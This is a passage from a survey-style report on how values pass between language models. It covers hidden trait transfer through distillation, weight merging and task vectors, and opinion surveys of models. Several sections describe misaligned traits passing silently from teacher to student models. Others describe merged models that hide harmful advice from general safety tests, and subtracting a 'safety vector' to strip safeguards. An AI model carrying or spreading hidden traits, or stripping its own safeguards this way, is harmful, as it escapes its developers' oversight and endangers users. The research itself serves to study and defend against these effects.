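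Stronger evidence comes from an intervention by Liu and colleagues, who added a penalty that applied whenever a student moved too far in the direction of the trait. Among Qwen students of a malicious teacher, misaligned answers fell from 29.5 to 6.4 per cent. Among students of an owl-loving teacher, expressions of that preference fell from 30.7 to 1.7 per cent. Accuracy on the number task hardly changed for Qwen, but in the animal experiments it fell by about four percentage points for Llama.

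The steering-vector account describes what the student ends up with, and the drift account describes how it gets there, so the two are compatible. Both fit the digit experiment, in which small shifts accumulated. They also share a practical weakness, because a developer must know the trait before blocking its direction.

### Whether cheap training causes the effect

In most of these experiments, the researchers trained students with low-rank adapters. This method keeps the model's original weights fixed and, for each large weight matrix, trains two much thinner matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full training adjusts about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 8 adjusts 65,536. The rank limits how many independent directions the change to each matrix can take.

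Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that hidden transfer is a by-product of this shortcut, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They trained students on 10,000 number lists at different ranks. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Both became weaker at higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights.

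The effect also depended heavily on the instructions given to the model. One group of students was trained with Qwen's standard instructions, which tell the model that it is Qwen. These students mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers about their preferences when tested with the same instructions, and in 12.9 per cent when tested without any. Another group was trained with instructions that called the model ChatGPT. These students mentioned wolves 97.9 per cent of the time under those instructions and 0.9 per cent under Qwen's. A test that uses different instructions from those used in training could therefore miss the trait.

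Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that the comparison of ranks was flawed because the best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, differs from one rank to another. When they tuned it separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3 per cent of the time. But training all the weights also passed on the preference when the student had far more distinct examples. Repeating a small set many times did not have the same effect.

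Adapters therefore strengthen the effect but do not create it. Other constraints on training also strengthened it. High-rank students that had barely acquired the preference from 10,000 lists acquired it strongly when Feng and colleagues penalised large weights in the students' adapters. The researchers suggest that such constraints favour simple solutions. A general liking for cats may be a simpler way to reproduce the teacher's lists than many separate adjustments to particular numbers.

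This makes general caution in training an unreliable safeguard. Liu and colleagues' penalty worked because it applied to one known direction. In the same experiments, keeping all of a student's probabilities close to the original model's could reduce malicious answers as much, but it lowered accuracy on the intended task by about 12 percentage points.

### How much passes between different models

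The theorem shows that a shared starting point is enough for a small effect, but not that it is necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested what a teacher and student need to have in common. They used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, which include versions that differ in only one or two respects. Most of their experiments used a Pythia model with 160 million weights, whereas the Qwen model in the other studies has about 7 billion.

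They trained thousands of students on number lists under many settings and compared them with control students whose teachers had no planted preference. The table shows how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control did. The last column covers only the students that passed this test, so it overstates the typical effect.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
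|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same initial weights but a different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different initial weights and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

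"Initial weights" here means the random numbers a model has before pretraining. Two models with the same initial weights end up with different weights if their training text is ordered differently, so only pairs that use the same model twice meet the theorem's conditions. Transfer was much stronger in those pairs, but some remained in all the others. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all of a model's weights, which confirms that adapters are not essential.

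An experiment with larger models found less transmission between different models. Liu and colleagues had Qwen, Llama and Gemma models teach one another with number lists, choosing the lists expected to influence each student most. When teacher and student were the same model, the student expressed the owl preference at a rate of 10.4 per cent for Qwen, 6.8 per cent for Llama and 29.3 per cent for Gemma. In the six pairs of different models, the rate was between 0.8 and 2.1 per cent, while Qwen and Llama had rates of about 1 per cent before training. Misaligned answers passed from one Qwen model to another at a rate of 45.2 per cent, but stayed below 1 per cent in every mixed pair.

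These findings conflict less than they seem to. Tang and colleagues tested a wide range of settings for any detectable transfer, and their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. Liu and colleagues used a fixed procedure and looked for a change in behaviour. Both found that whether the teacher and student share a model makes a large difference.

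Small models may also pick up the trait partly from how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with random ones in which each number appeared about as often as in the originals. The random lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. Earlier researchers had shuffled a teacher's numbers among its answers in larger chat models and lost most of the effect. The order of the numbers seems to matter more in those models, and another model may not associate the same patterns with the same animal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that adding random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared made transfer stronger, which suggests that the signal depends on accidental connections within a particular model.

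Blank and colleagues report that hidden transfer in language models requires an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the size of the training step separately for each weight. But Nief, Feng and Tang and their colleagues all obtained transfer without one. They needed a suitable learning rate or more data, so Blank and colleagues' failure to obtain it probably reflects their settings, not a general rule.

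Preferences passed between models more readily when the teacher supplied probabilities for text the student had written. Tang and colleagues tested this method on 30 pairs of different models with compatible vocabularies, and a preference for bears passed in 26. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the preference passed more strongly than it did from a teacher that shared the student's base model. But much of this influence was not hidden in the same sense, because the teacher's probabilities covered animal names even though the student's text contained none. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each point, ignoring animal names greatly reduced the effect, and almost eliminated it when a Pythia model with 160 million weights taught one with 410 million.

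Ordinary prose can carry preferences between model families too. The main 2026 study that Tang and colleagues cite for this is *Phantom Transfer*, by Andrew Draganov and colleagues. As Feng and colleagues describe it, a teacher model that favored something, such as the United Kingdom, answered everyday requests, and a filter removed every answer that seemed to refer to the favored subject. An AI judge that had been given the preference helped with this. Later researchers found that people and AI judges could often still detect the preference in the remaining text. The preference may therefore pass between families through subtle differences in meaning that any competent model can pick up.

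### Finding an inherited trait afterwards

Developers usually don't know which traits to look for, and a direct question can miss a trait the model has. Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal, but still mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and everyday answers. The trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes develop a preference for something similar to the teacher's favourite rather than for the favourite itself.

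Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, offer a way to find a trait without naming it first. The teacher writes examples for several different tasks, and the researchers train a separate copy of the base model on each set. The tasks require different skills, so they should change the copies' weights in different ways. A trait that is present in all of the teacher's work should change every copy in much the same way. If Δ̄ is the average change and the matrix S records how the changes vary among copies, the direction of the trait is approximately that of

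S⁻¹Δ̄

Multiplying by S⁻¹, the inverse of S, reduces the influence of directions in which the copies disagree.

The researchers planted animal preferences and used ten tasks, including number lists, news summaries and mathematics. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and tested it on a student trained on the tenth. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. Strongly amplifying it made the student mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which could reveal the trait to someone who didn't know what to look for.

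Egan and colleagues have tested the method on only one Qwen model, with rank-8 adapters and teachers that had the same instruction for every task. They have not tried it on behaviours that appear only after a trigger. The calculation always produces a direction, even if there is no trait to find, so a person must interpret the result. The method also requires enough access to the teacher to collect examples for many tasks, which an outsider with only the finished student would lack.

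### Shared weights and shared owners

Whether hidden traits pass between two models depends more on shared starting weights than on a shared developer. Models from two companies that build on Alibaba's Qwen could pass such traits to each other quite easily. Further training does not necessarily break the connection. Blank and colleagues took two OLMo models from the same family, one trained as an ordinary assistant and the other to reason at length, and found that each model's steering vectors helped it predict the other's biased output. They did not test whether a student would acquire the trait.

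A developer that repeatedly distils its models into fresh copies of one base model should therefore expect some hidden traits to persist, even if it filters the text carefully. Commercial training sets, such as DeepSeek's, are much larger than most in the experiments, so training all the weights may protect less than Nief and colleagues' results suggest. Moving to a newly pretrained base model would probably stop many hidden traits from passing on, but not values that the older model expresses openly in its answers.

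The same reasoning applies when one company distils another's model. DeepSeek's R1 and the Qwen models trained on its answers had different base models, so hidden traits probably passed weakly, if at all. Attitudes that affected the content or tone of those answers were more likely to pass. If a company could also obtain a competitor's token probabilities, its own model might inherit more, at least where the two models had compatible vocabularies.

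Developers can't rule out this kind of inheritance only by training a copy of the teacher on the teacher's outputs. Tang and colleagues compared versions of one Pythia model saved at different points in pretraining and found that some were good teachers but poor students. Number lists generated by one such version produced a stronger preference in later versions than in a copy of that same version.

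## What happens to values when model weights are merged

Distillation passes values through a model's outputs. A developer can also combine two models by doing arithmetic on their weights, which is called model merging. Merging needs no training examples and little computing power, so anyone who can download two related models can make a third from them.

### Averages and differences

The simplest method is a weighted average. If W_A and W_B are the weights of two models, the merged model has the weights

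W = (1-λ)W_A + λW_B

where λ (lambda) is the second model's share. At λ = 0.5, every weight is halfway between its values in the two models.

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) works with changes instead of whole models. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, moves a base model's weights from W_0 to W_A. The difference is the task vector:

τ_A = W_A - W_0

A developer can add it to any model with the same arrangement of layers and weights:

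W = W_B + ατ_A

Here α sets the strength of the change. A negative α subtracts the change, which should weaken whatever the fine-tuning taught.

Suppose a base model has only three weights. One developer fine-tunes it to admit mistakes, and another fine-tunes it to be brief.

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | -0.20 | 0.10 |
| Candid model | 0.70 | -0.20 | 0.00 |
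| Brief model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Average of the candid and brief models | 0.55 | -0.05 | 0.06 |
| Brief model plus the candid model's task vector | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Merge by the TIES method | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Averaging keeps half of each developer's change. Adding the task vector keeps both changes in full, but they partly cancel in the first weight because one developer raised it by 0.20 and the other lowered it by 0.10.

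*TIES-Merging* (2023) introduced a method for dealing with such conflicts. As *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) explains, the method first sets each model's smallest changes to zero, which here removes the brief model's change of 0.02. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total. The candid model's change to the first weight is larger, so the method keeps it in full and discards the brief model's change. Another method, DARE, drops some of each model's changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. DARE-TIES combines the two methods.

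### Why the models need a common ancestor

Averaging two models' weights makes sense only if a given weight has the same function in both models. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. If both weights are 1, the network returns its input unchanged, and the same is true if both are -1. But the average of these two networks has two weights of 0, so it always returns 0.

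Large networks have a similar problem, because networks trained separately can use different internal units for the same function. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) note that models trained from different bases need their units matched up before merging. Fine-tuned versions of the same base usually don't, because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly.

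Merging can fail even when models share a starting point. *LEMUR* (2026) describes two control programs for a simulated running robot, trained from the same initial weights for two teachers. One teacher valued two goals in the ratio 60 to 40, and the other 40 to 60. Although their priorities were similar, averaging the programs' weights did not produce an adequate compromise. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) compared all pairs of 70 image models fine-tuned from one base, and found that merging worked best when fine-tuning had moved both models in similar directions.

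### Gene transfer or two parents?

Bacteria inherit most of their genes from their parent cell, but they can also acquire genes from other cells. Some take up loose DNA from their surroundings, and others receive it from a neighbour by direct contact. Biologists call this horizontal gene transfer. It can carry antibiotic resistance from one species to another.

Adding a task vector to an existing model resembles horizontal gene transfer between bacteria. The recipient keeps most of its character, the donor is unchanged, and the two may be contemporaries. But a gene is a distinct stretch of DNA, while a task vector may alter nearly every weight in the recipient and disturb tendencies unrelated to its purpose. Bacteria can also use genes from distant species, whereas a task vector is normally useful only in models built from the same base model.

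Averaging two whole models is more like having two parents, except that human parents pass on intact copies of genes, not averages. Averaging is closer to blending inheritance, an older theory in which the parents' characteristics mix like paint. Blending quickly removes variety. If models pair up at random and their averages form the next generation, the variance of each weight halves with each generation, leaving about 6 per cent after four generations.

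| Operation | What the new model receives | Closest biological comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Adding one task vector to an existing model | The recipient's weights plus a change from another model | Horizontal gene transfer |
| Averaging two whole models | A mixture of both models in every weight | Two parents, with blending |
| Merging by TIES | One side's change wherever the two conflict | Two parents, with one version dominant |
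| Stacking layers from different models | Whole layers from each model | Two parents, with genes passed on intact |

Averaging, TIES and stacking transmit values vertically from two parents. The values carried by a task vector pass horizontally if the donor and recipient exist at the same time, though the recipient's other values pass to the new model vertically.

### When one tendency overwrites another

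*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), by Hasan Hammoud and colleagues, showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result less safe. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Google's Gemma-3-1B-IT to improve safety in different ways. One was trained to refuse disguised harmful requests, and the other to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale. They then merged the two in equal shares.

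| Model | Refuses disguised harmful requests | Grades harm correctly | Answers harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.7% | 0.3% | 92.9% |
| Trained to refuse | 88.0% | 0.8% | 73.8% |
| Trained to grade | 0.8% | 77.0% | 100.0% |
| Average | 81.1% | 12.7% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 82.2% | 0.6% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 85.3% | 0.8% | 72.9% |

The averaged model kept almost all of the tendency to refuse disguised requests, but its grading accuracy fell below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. If the tendencies had blended in proportion, it would have refused about 44 per cent of the disguised requests and graded about 39 per cent of the prompts correctly.

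The two sets of changes were almost at right angles, so they did not oppose each other overall. But refusal training changed each layer four to five times as much as grading training did, partly because it used about 262,000 examples, compared with only 9,000 for grading. TIES kept the refusing model's sign in 73.5 per cent of the weights where the two models' changes had conflicting signs.

When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing model on 9,000 examples, the averaged model refused 58.8 per cent of disguised requests but still graded only 10.5 per cent of prompts correctly. DARE-TIES now produced a model that refused only 29.2 per cent of the requests but graded 20.0 per cent of the prompts correctly. The size of the changes evidently affects the results but does not fully explain them. Grading may also be easier to disrupt, because a model that refuses to discuss a prompt can't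 grade it.

### Harmful tendencies and their partners

In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) scaled both models' weight changes to the same size to reduce the effect of size on the merge. They used Qwen and Llama models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice. They merged a medical model with either a financial one or a model fine-tuned on a harmless task. All the weight changes were low-rank adapters.

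The table shows how much broad misalignment remained after merging, as a percentage of a baseline. When both models were misaligned, the baseline is the weighted average of their rates. When one was harmless, the baseline is the misaligned model's original rate.

| Partner's share | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, harmless partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, harmless partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
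| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 20% | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

When a misaligned model was merged in equal parts with a harmless one, almost none of the misalignment remained, although proportional blending would have left half. Scaling down the misaligned model's weight changes without merging it gave a similar result, so the behaviour may need changes above a certain strength. Merging two misaligned models preserved most of the misalignment even though they had learned it from different subjects, probably because their weights had moved in a similar direction.

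Merging weakened the broad misalignment more than the narrow habit of giving bad advice. When the harmless partner's share was 40 per cent, the Qwen medical model kept 37 per cent of its tendency to give harmful medical answers but only 10 per cent of its general misalignment. A developer who tested the merged model only on general questions might therefore conclude that it was safe.

The partner's strength also matters. When Zhou and Rodolà merged models without matching the size of their changes, a strongly aligned partner fine-tuned for retrieving information removed both kinds of harmful conduct with a share of only 10 per cent. The result also depended on the merging method. On Qwen, a 10 per cent share of a harmless partner left 85 per cent of the broad misalignment after ordinary averaging and 48 per cent after TIES.

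These results are compatible with the warning from Hammoud and colleagues, because a misaligned model could still make the merged model misaligned if its weight changes were larger than its partners', or if a partner had the same fault.

Merging models trained on separate tasks did not reproduce an ability that depended on training for both tasks together. Zhou and Rodolà asked models that answer questions about another model's internal activity to uncover a secret word. A model trained on two tasks together found the word in 23.7 per cent of cases. Models trained on only one of the tasks never exceeded 9.5 per cent, and merges of them reached at most 12.6 per cent. If some values likewise emerge only when a model learns several things together, merging models that learned those things separately might not reproduce them.

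### Tendencies that come in degrees

Some tendencies do blend. In *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, Ji (2026) trained 12 pairs of tiny networks with 322 weights each. Both networks in a pair started from the same weights, but one learned to keep a promise to run a workshop, and the other learned to run whichever workshop helped more people.

The average of each pair followed a consistent compromise. It broke the promise in all three test cases where doing so would help three more people, and kept it in both cases where only one more person would benefit. It therefore chose the larger group in 60 per cent of conflicts, which might look almost random. When the network that favoured larger groups was given 75 per cent of the weight in the average, the merged network chose the larger group 97.5 per cent of the time. Random changes of the same size produced that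 choice only 2.0 per cent of the time. The networks are far simpler than a language model, but the results show that a researcher surveying merged models could mistake a new, intermediate value for inconsistency.

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, found gradual changes in full-sized models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on dialogues that expressed a high or low level of one of five personality traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness, then added each task vector to the original model at strengths from 0.1 to 2.0. Another AI model scored the merged models' interview answers on a five-point scale. The scores correlated with the strength of the task vector at above 0.9. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. Strengths above 1 exaggerated a trait beyond what fine-tuning had produced.

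When Sun and colleagues added task vectors for all five traits at once, the average correlation between strength and score fell to about 0.58. DARE raised it to 0.65, while written instructions reached 0.83. The task vectors overlapped, perhaps because they all came from training on similar dialogues.

Subtraction also had side effects. Subtracting the task vector for high extraversion lowered the extraversion score from 2.80 to 1.35, as expected. Subtracting the vector for a low level of a trait should have raised the score for that trait, but all five scores fell below the original model's. The altered models often replied that they were AIs without feelings, so subtraction had probably also removed part of their general conversational style.

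The experiment closest to gene transfer used Korean and Chinese versions of Llama. The task vector for high extraversion, learned from English dialogues, raised the Korean model's score from 3.15 to 4.44 and the Chinese model's from 2.25 to 3.75. For the Korean model, however, the researchers also reduced the existing fine-tuning to 60 per cent of its original strength and added the personality vector at 140 per cent.

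### Restoring and removing safeguards

Developers can use the same arithmetic to restore safety that fine-tuning has weakened. *LANGUAGE MODELS ARE HOMER SIMPSON!* describes adding a "safety vector" to a fine-tuned model, with little loss of skill. *SafeMERGE* merges safety-trained layers only into the layers that fine-tuning has moved away from safe behaviour. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues combined the weight changes from specialist training with those from safety training, and obtained specialist models that were safer and still useful. But the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that anyone who has a model's safety vector can subtract it to remove the model's safeguards.

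Safeguards also weaken if a developer merges a finished assistant with its own base model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) did this with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As the base model's share rose, scores for avoiding toxic text fell to roughly the base models' level of 43 to 60 per cent. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60 and 62 per cent. The merged models kept the base models' knowledge but lost some of the behaviour that later training had added.

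*Will it Merge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in abilities. Fine-tuned abilities survived merging better if the base model already knew something about the task. If this also applies to values, those a model absorbed from human text in pretraining should survive merging better than those a developer added afterwards. The merging method could strengthen this effect. Hitit and colleagues merged up to 12 fine-tuned versions of each of four base models and found that the TIES method produced models that performed much like the base. They measured only abilities, but a method that largely cancels fine-tuning would probably return a model to its base's values too.

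### Letting a search choose the mixture

Developers can let a program choose each parent's share. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), from Sakana AI, describes a search similar to selective breeding. A program generates many merging recipes, builds and tests the resulting models, and creates new recipes from those whose models scored best. A recipe may set how much each parent contributes to each layer, or the order in which text passes through layers from different models.

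The search combined a Japanese language model with two models trained for mathematics. The best merge averaged 70.5 across nine Japanese-language tests, compared with 66.1, 60.1 and 56.5 for its parents. It also outscored Llama 2 70B, a model ten times its size, which averaged 64.5. A merge that only rearranged intact layers averaged 53.2, lower than any parent.

These tests measured skills, so the search did not select for or against a value that did not affect the scores. Such a value might still spread if it came from the same layers as a useful skill. Geneticists call the equivalent process hitchhiking, in which a gene with no advantage spreads because it lies close to an advantageous one. A developer could reduce this risk by including tests of conduct in the search, though only for the values those tests cover.

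### How merging changes speed and stability

The earlier equation for learning from two parents gives a rough idea of what repeated merging would do. Suppose models merge in random pairs, in equal shares, and a trait always dominates when only one parent has it. The bias s_v is then 1, and the share of models with the trait changes from p to

p' = 2p - p²

A trait that starts in 1 per cent of models passes 50 per cent after seven rounds, compared with 48 rounds at the bias of 0.1 used earlier. If the trait instead disappears whenever either parent lacks it, s_v is -1 and p' = p². A trait found in 10 per cent of models then falls to 1 per cent after one round and to 0.01 per cent after two.

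The refusal habit in Choudhary and colleagues' experiment had a bias close to 1, and the broad misalignment in Zhou and Rodolà's had one close to -1. A larger change or a different partner model could reverse either outcome, so neither figure is a fixed property of the trait. If developers tend to merge models that already share a harmful tendency, it will also persist much longer than it would if models were paired at random.

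Merging can therefore make vertical transmission less predictable than the human models assume, and also faster, because a new generation may take an afternoon instead of months of training. Adding a task vector can be faster still, since thousands of developers could add a published one to their models on the same day. But the vector would work reliably only in models with the same base, so a value that spreads this way through the Llama family would still need another route, such as distillation or human-written text, to reach Qwen.

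## Survey studies of whose opinions language models give

If language models absorb values from the people who wrote their training text, their opinions should resemble those people's. Researchers have looked for such resemblances by giving models public opinion surveys. Most current models, including Chinese ones, answer more like people in rich Western countries than like people elsewhere. It is less clear whether the answers reflect lasting values, or where those values came from.

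### Comparing a model's answers with a group's

A poll yields a distribution of answers, such as 60 per cent for one option and 40 per cent for another, and so can a language model. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put a question and its lettered options into the model's context and recorded the probability the model gave to each letter as the next token. They dropped the probability of refusing to answer and rescaled the others to add up to 1. Researchers who can't see the probabilities ask the same question many times and count the answers.

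To compare the model with a group of people, Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, W. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving a tenth of the answers by one option costs 0.1 and moving them by two options costs 0.2. With N options, the similarity on one question is

1 - W/(N-1)

and the overall score is the average across questions. A score of 1 means the two distributions match exactly.

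The measure accounts for the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-option scale that ends in "not at all". A model that always answers "a fair amount", one step away, scores 0.67, while one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, include a two-option question on whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. Their model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent, while 41.2 per cent of Americans and 83.08 per cent of Russians chose it. If everyone else chose democracy, W is the difference between the shares. The model's similarity is then 1 - (0.412 - 0.0135), or about 0.60, to Americans and about 0.18 to Russians.

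A model that answered by coin toss would score higher with both groups, at 0.91 with Americans and 0.67 with Russians. A model scores higher when its answers are spread out as people's are, and random answers are also spread out. A high score is therefore weak evidence of shared opinions unless the model also resembles some groups more than others.

Durmus and colleagues used a different measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance. It averages the two distributions, P and Q, to get a third, M, and then calculates

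√(½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M))

Subtracting this from 1 gives the similarity. With logarithms to base 2, the example comes to about 0.55 for Americans and 0.22 for Russians. This measure ignores the order of the options. Yang lists several other measures in use, including simple correlation, so scores from different studies are rarely comparable.

### The first large surveys

Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 questions from 15 American polls by the Pew Research Center, on subjects from guns to personal relationships. They compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the overall public than any of the models was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

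Base models most resembled moderates, people with low incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. The table compares the base model davinci with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further with human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
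| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The post-trained model scored lower with every group, including liberals, because it usually put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one answer. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99 per cent of the time, making them more uniform than those of Democrats. This uniformity resembles the conformity that voting among raters or strong reward training can produce. OpenAI's smallest model in the test, ada, scored highest with most groups, perhaps because its answers were closer to random.

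Durmus and colleagues extended the method to other countries. They asked one Anthropic model the questions in GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset they assembled from 2,203 questions in Pew's international polls and 353 in the World Values Survey. The model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model answer like people who speak those languages. Asking how someone from a particular country would respond had more effect, but could produce a caricature. When asked how a Russian would respond, the model called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 73.9 per cent of the time and acceptable 0.5 per cent of the time. Among actual Russians, the figures were about 31 per cent and 42.1 per cent respectively.

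### What GPT-3 did to texts from other cultures

Another way to detect a model's values is to have it summarise a text that expresses different ones. In 2021, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3 this way, as they describe in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026). The model had little training beyond pretraining, and 93 per cent of its training text was in English. The researchers chose laws, speeches and philosophical works whose values differed from those common in the United States, then judged whether GPT-3's summaries kept the original values.

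| Source text | Value it expresses | Summaries that kept the value |
|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law | Public safety comes before gun ownership | 4 of 6 |
| Simone de Beauvoir, *The Second Sex* | Criticism of men's wish to dominate women | 3 of 9 |
| Angela Merkel's 2015 speech on refugees | A constitutional duty toward people in flight | 6 of 20 |
| French government text on secularism | Secularism unites the nation | 1 of 12 |
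| United Nations convention on women's rights | Equal rights to decide on having children | 7 of 8 |

One summary of the firearms law reversed its meaning. It warned of the end of the right to self-defence and urged Australians to lobby against the bill. Six of the nine summaries of de Beauvoir altered her values, and one turned her criticism into advice that women find dangerous men attractive. Half of the Merkel summaries did the same to hers, including one that had her call for limits on immigration. (The rest of the failures in these tests were mostly irrelevant or incoherent.)

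The firearms example fits American opinion quite well. In the World Values Survey, 69.5 per cent of Americans preferred freedom to security, compared with 51.2 per cent of Australians. But the United Nations text, which supports reproductive choice, doesn't fit, since 61.8 per cent of Americans placed abortion in the less justifiable half of the scale. Johnson and colleagues suggest that language negotiated among many countries is harder to reinterpret. Such official wording may also have been more common in GPT-3's training data.

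The study gives better evidence that GPT-3 could replace a text's values than of how often it did so or whether the replacements were American. The researchers call their examples illustrative, and OpenAI kept changing the model during the tests. They also had no comparison set of ordinary texts with mainstream American values, so they could not tell whether the model was summarising badly and would have distorted some of those texts too.

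### Which people current models resemble

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 people in 30 countries. The models answered questions from the European Social Survey 20 times in English, and the researchers used each model's most common answer to each question. If a person and a model were d steps apart on a scale with R options, their similarity on that question was 1 - d/R.

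On average, the models were closest to Swedes and furthest from Bulgarians. The gap between these countries was 0.09, or just under half a step per question on a five-point scale. Models were also closer to people with more education, higher incomes and less religious belief. Among religious groups, Protestants were closest and Muslims furthest, with a gap of 0.051. Eastern Orthodox respondents were almost as far away as Muslims.

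These differences are modest. They hardly changed when Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country to have the same mix of education, income and other characteristics, so they do not arise simply because Sweden, for example, has more graduates than Bulgaria. A person's country alone explained between 7.3 and 27.8 per cent of the variation in similarity, depending on the model.

If models mainly reproduce the views of people who write online, they should resemble heavy internet users most. Wightman and colleagues found that people who spent the most time online were closer than average to the models, but so were those who spent the least. Time online is a rough measure of who writes the training text, since most users read far more than they publish.

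Models from many developers give left-leaning answers to political questionnaires. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) placed five models on the Political Compass, which has an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. All five were economically left-wing in English, Spanish and French, and 14 of the 15 combinations of model and language were socially libertarian. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a much larger test by Sakhawat and colleagues, which placed 96.3 per cent of models in the left-libertarian quarter. However, the paper argues that a model's apparent politics depend on the questionnaire.

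### Whether Chinese models answer differently

Chinese law requires models to embody socialist values, so Chinese models are a good test of whether developers' intentions outweigh shared training text and methods. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models 36 statements about morality and asked them 19 World Values Survey questions about how justifiable actions such as divorce or corporal punishment are.

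The researchers compared the pattern of each model's answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people. They used cosine similarity to compare which items each respondent rated above or below their own average, regardless of how high their ratings were overall. All 20 models answered more like the Americans. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans was on average about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, and this gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. Asking in Chinese or telling the model it was Chinese also had small effects.

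Much of the difference on the survey questions came from the models and the Americans being more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex, and less accepting of corporal punishment and wrongly claimed government benefits. Chinese models on average rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, which is hard to explain by their developers' nationality.

A model's origin can matter more on questions that directly concern a government. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models shared many positions, including support for equal rights for women, but all the models except DeepSeek's agreed that China does not respect minority rights. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* discusses work by Buyl and colleagues, who claim that models reflect their creators' ideology and that Chinese models are more favourable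 to centralised government.

These findings are compatible if developers share most of their sources but intervene on a few subjects. Shared sources would lead language models to give similar answers to questions about family life or punishment, as the mathematical models of one-to-many transmission predict. A developer could still train its model to answer differently on a sensitive subject, and this would barely change the results of a survey that averages over many questions.

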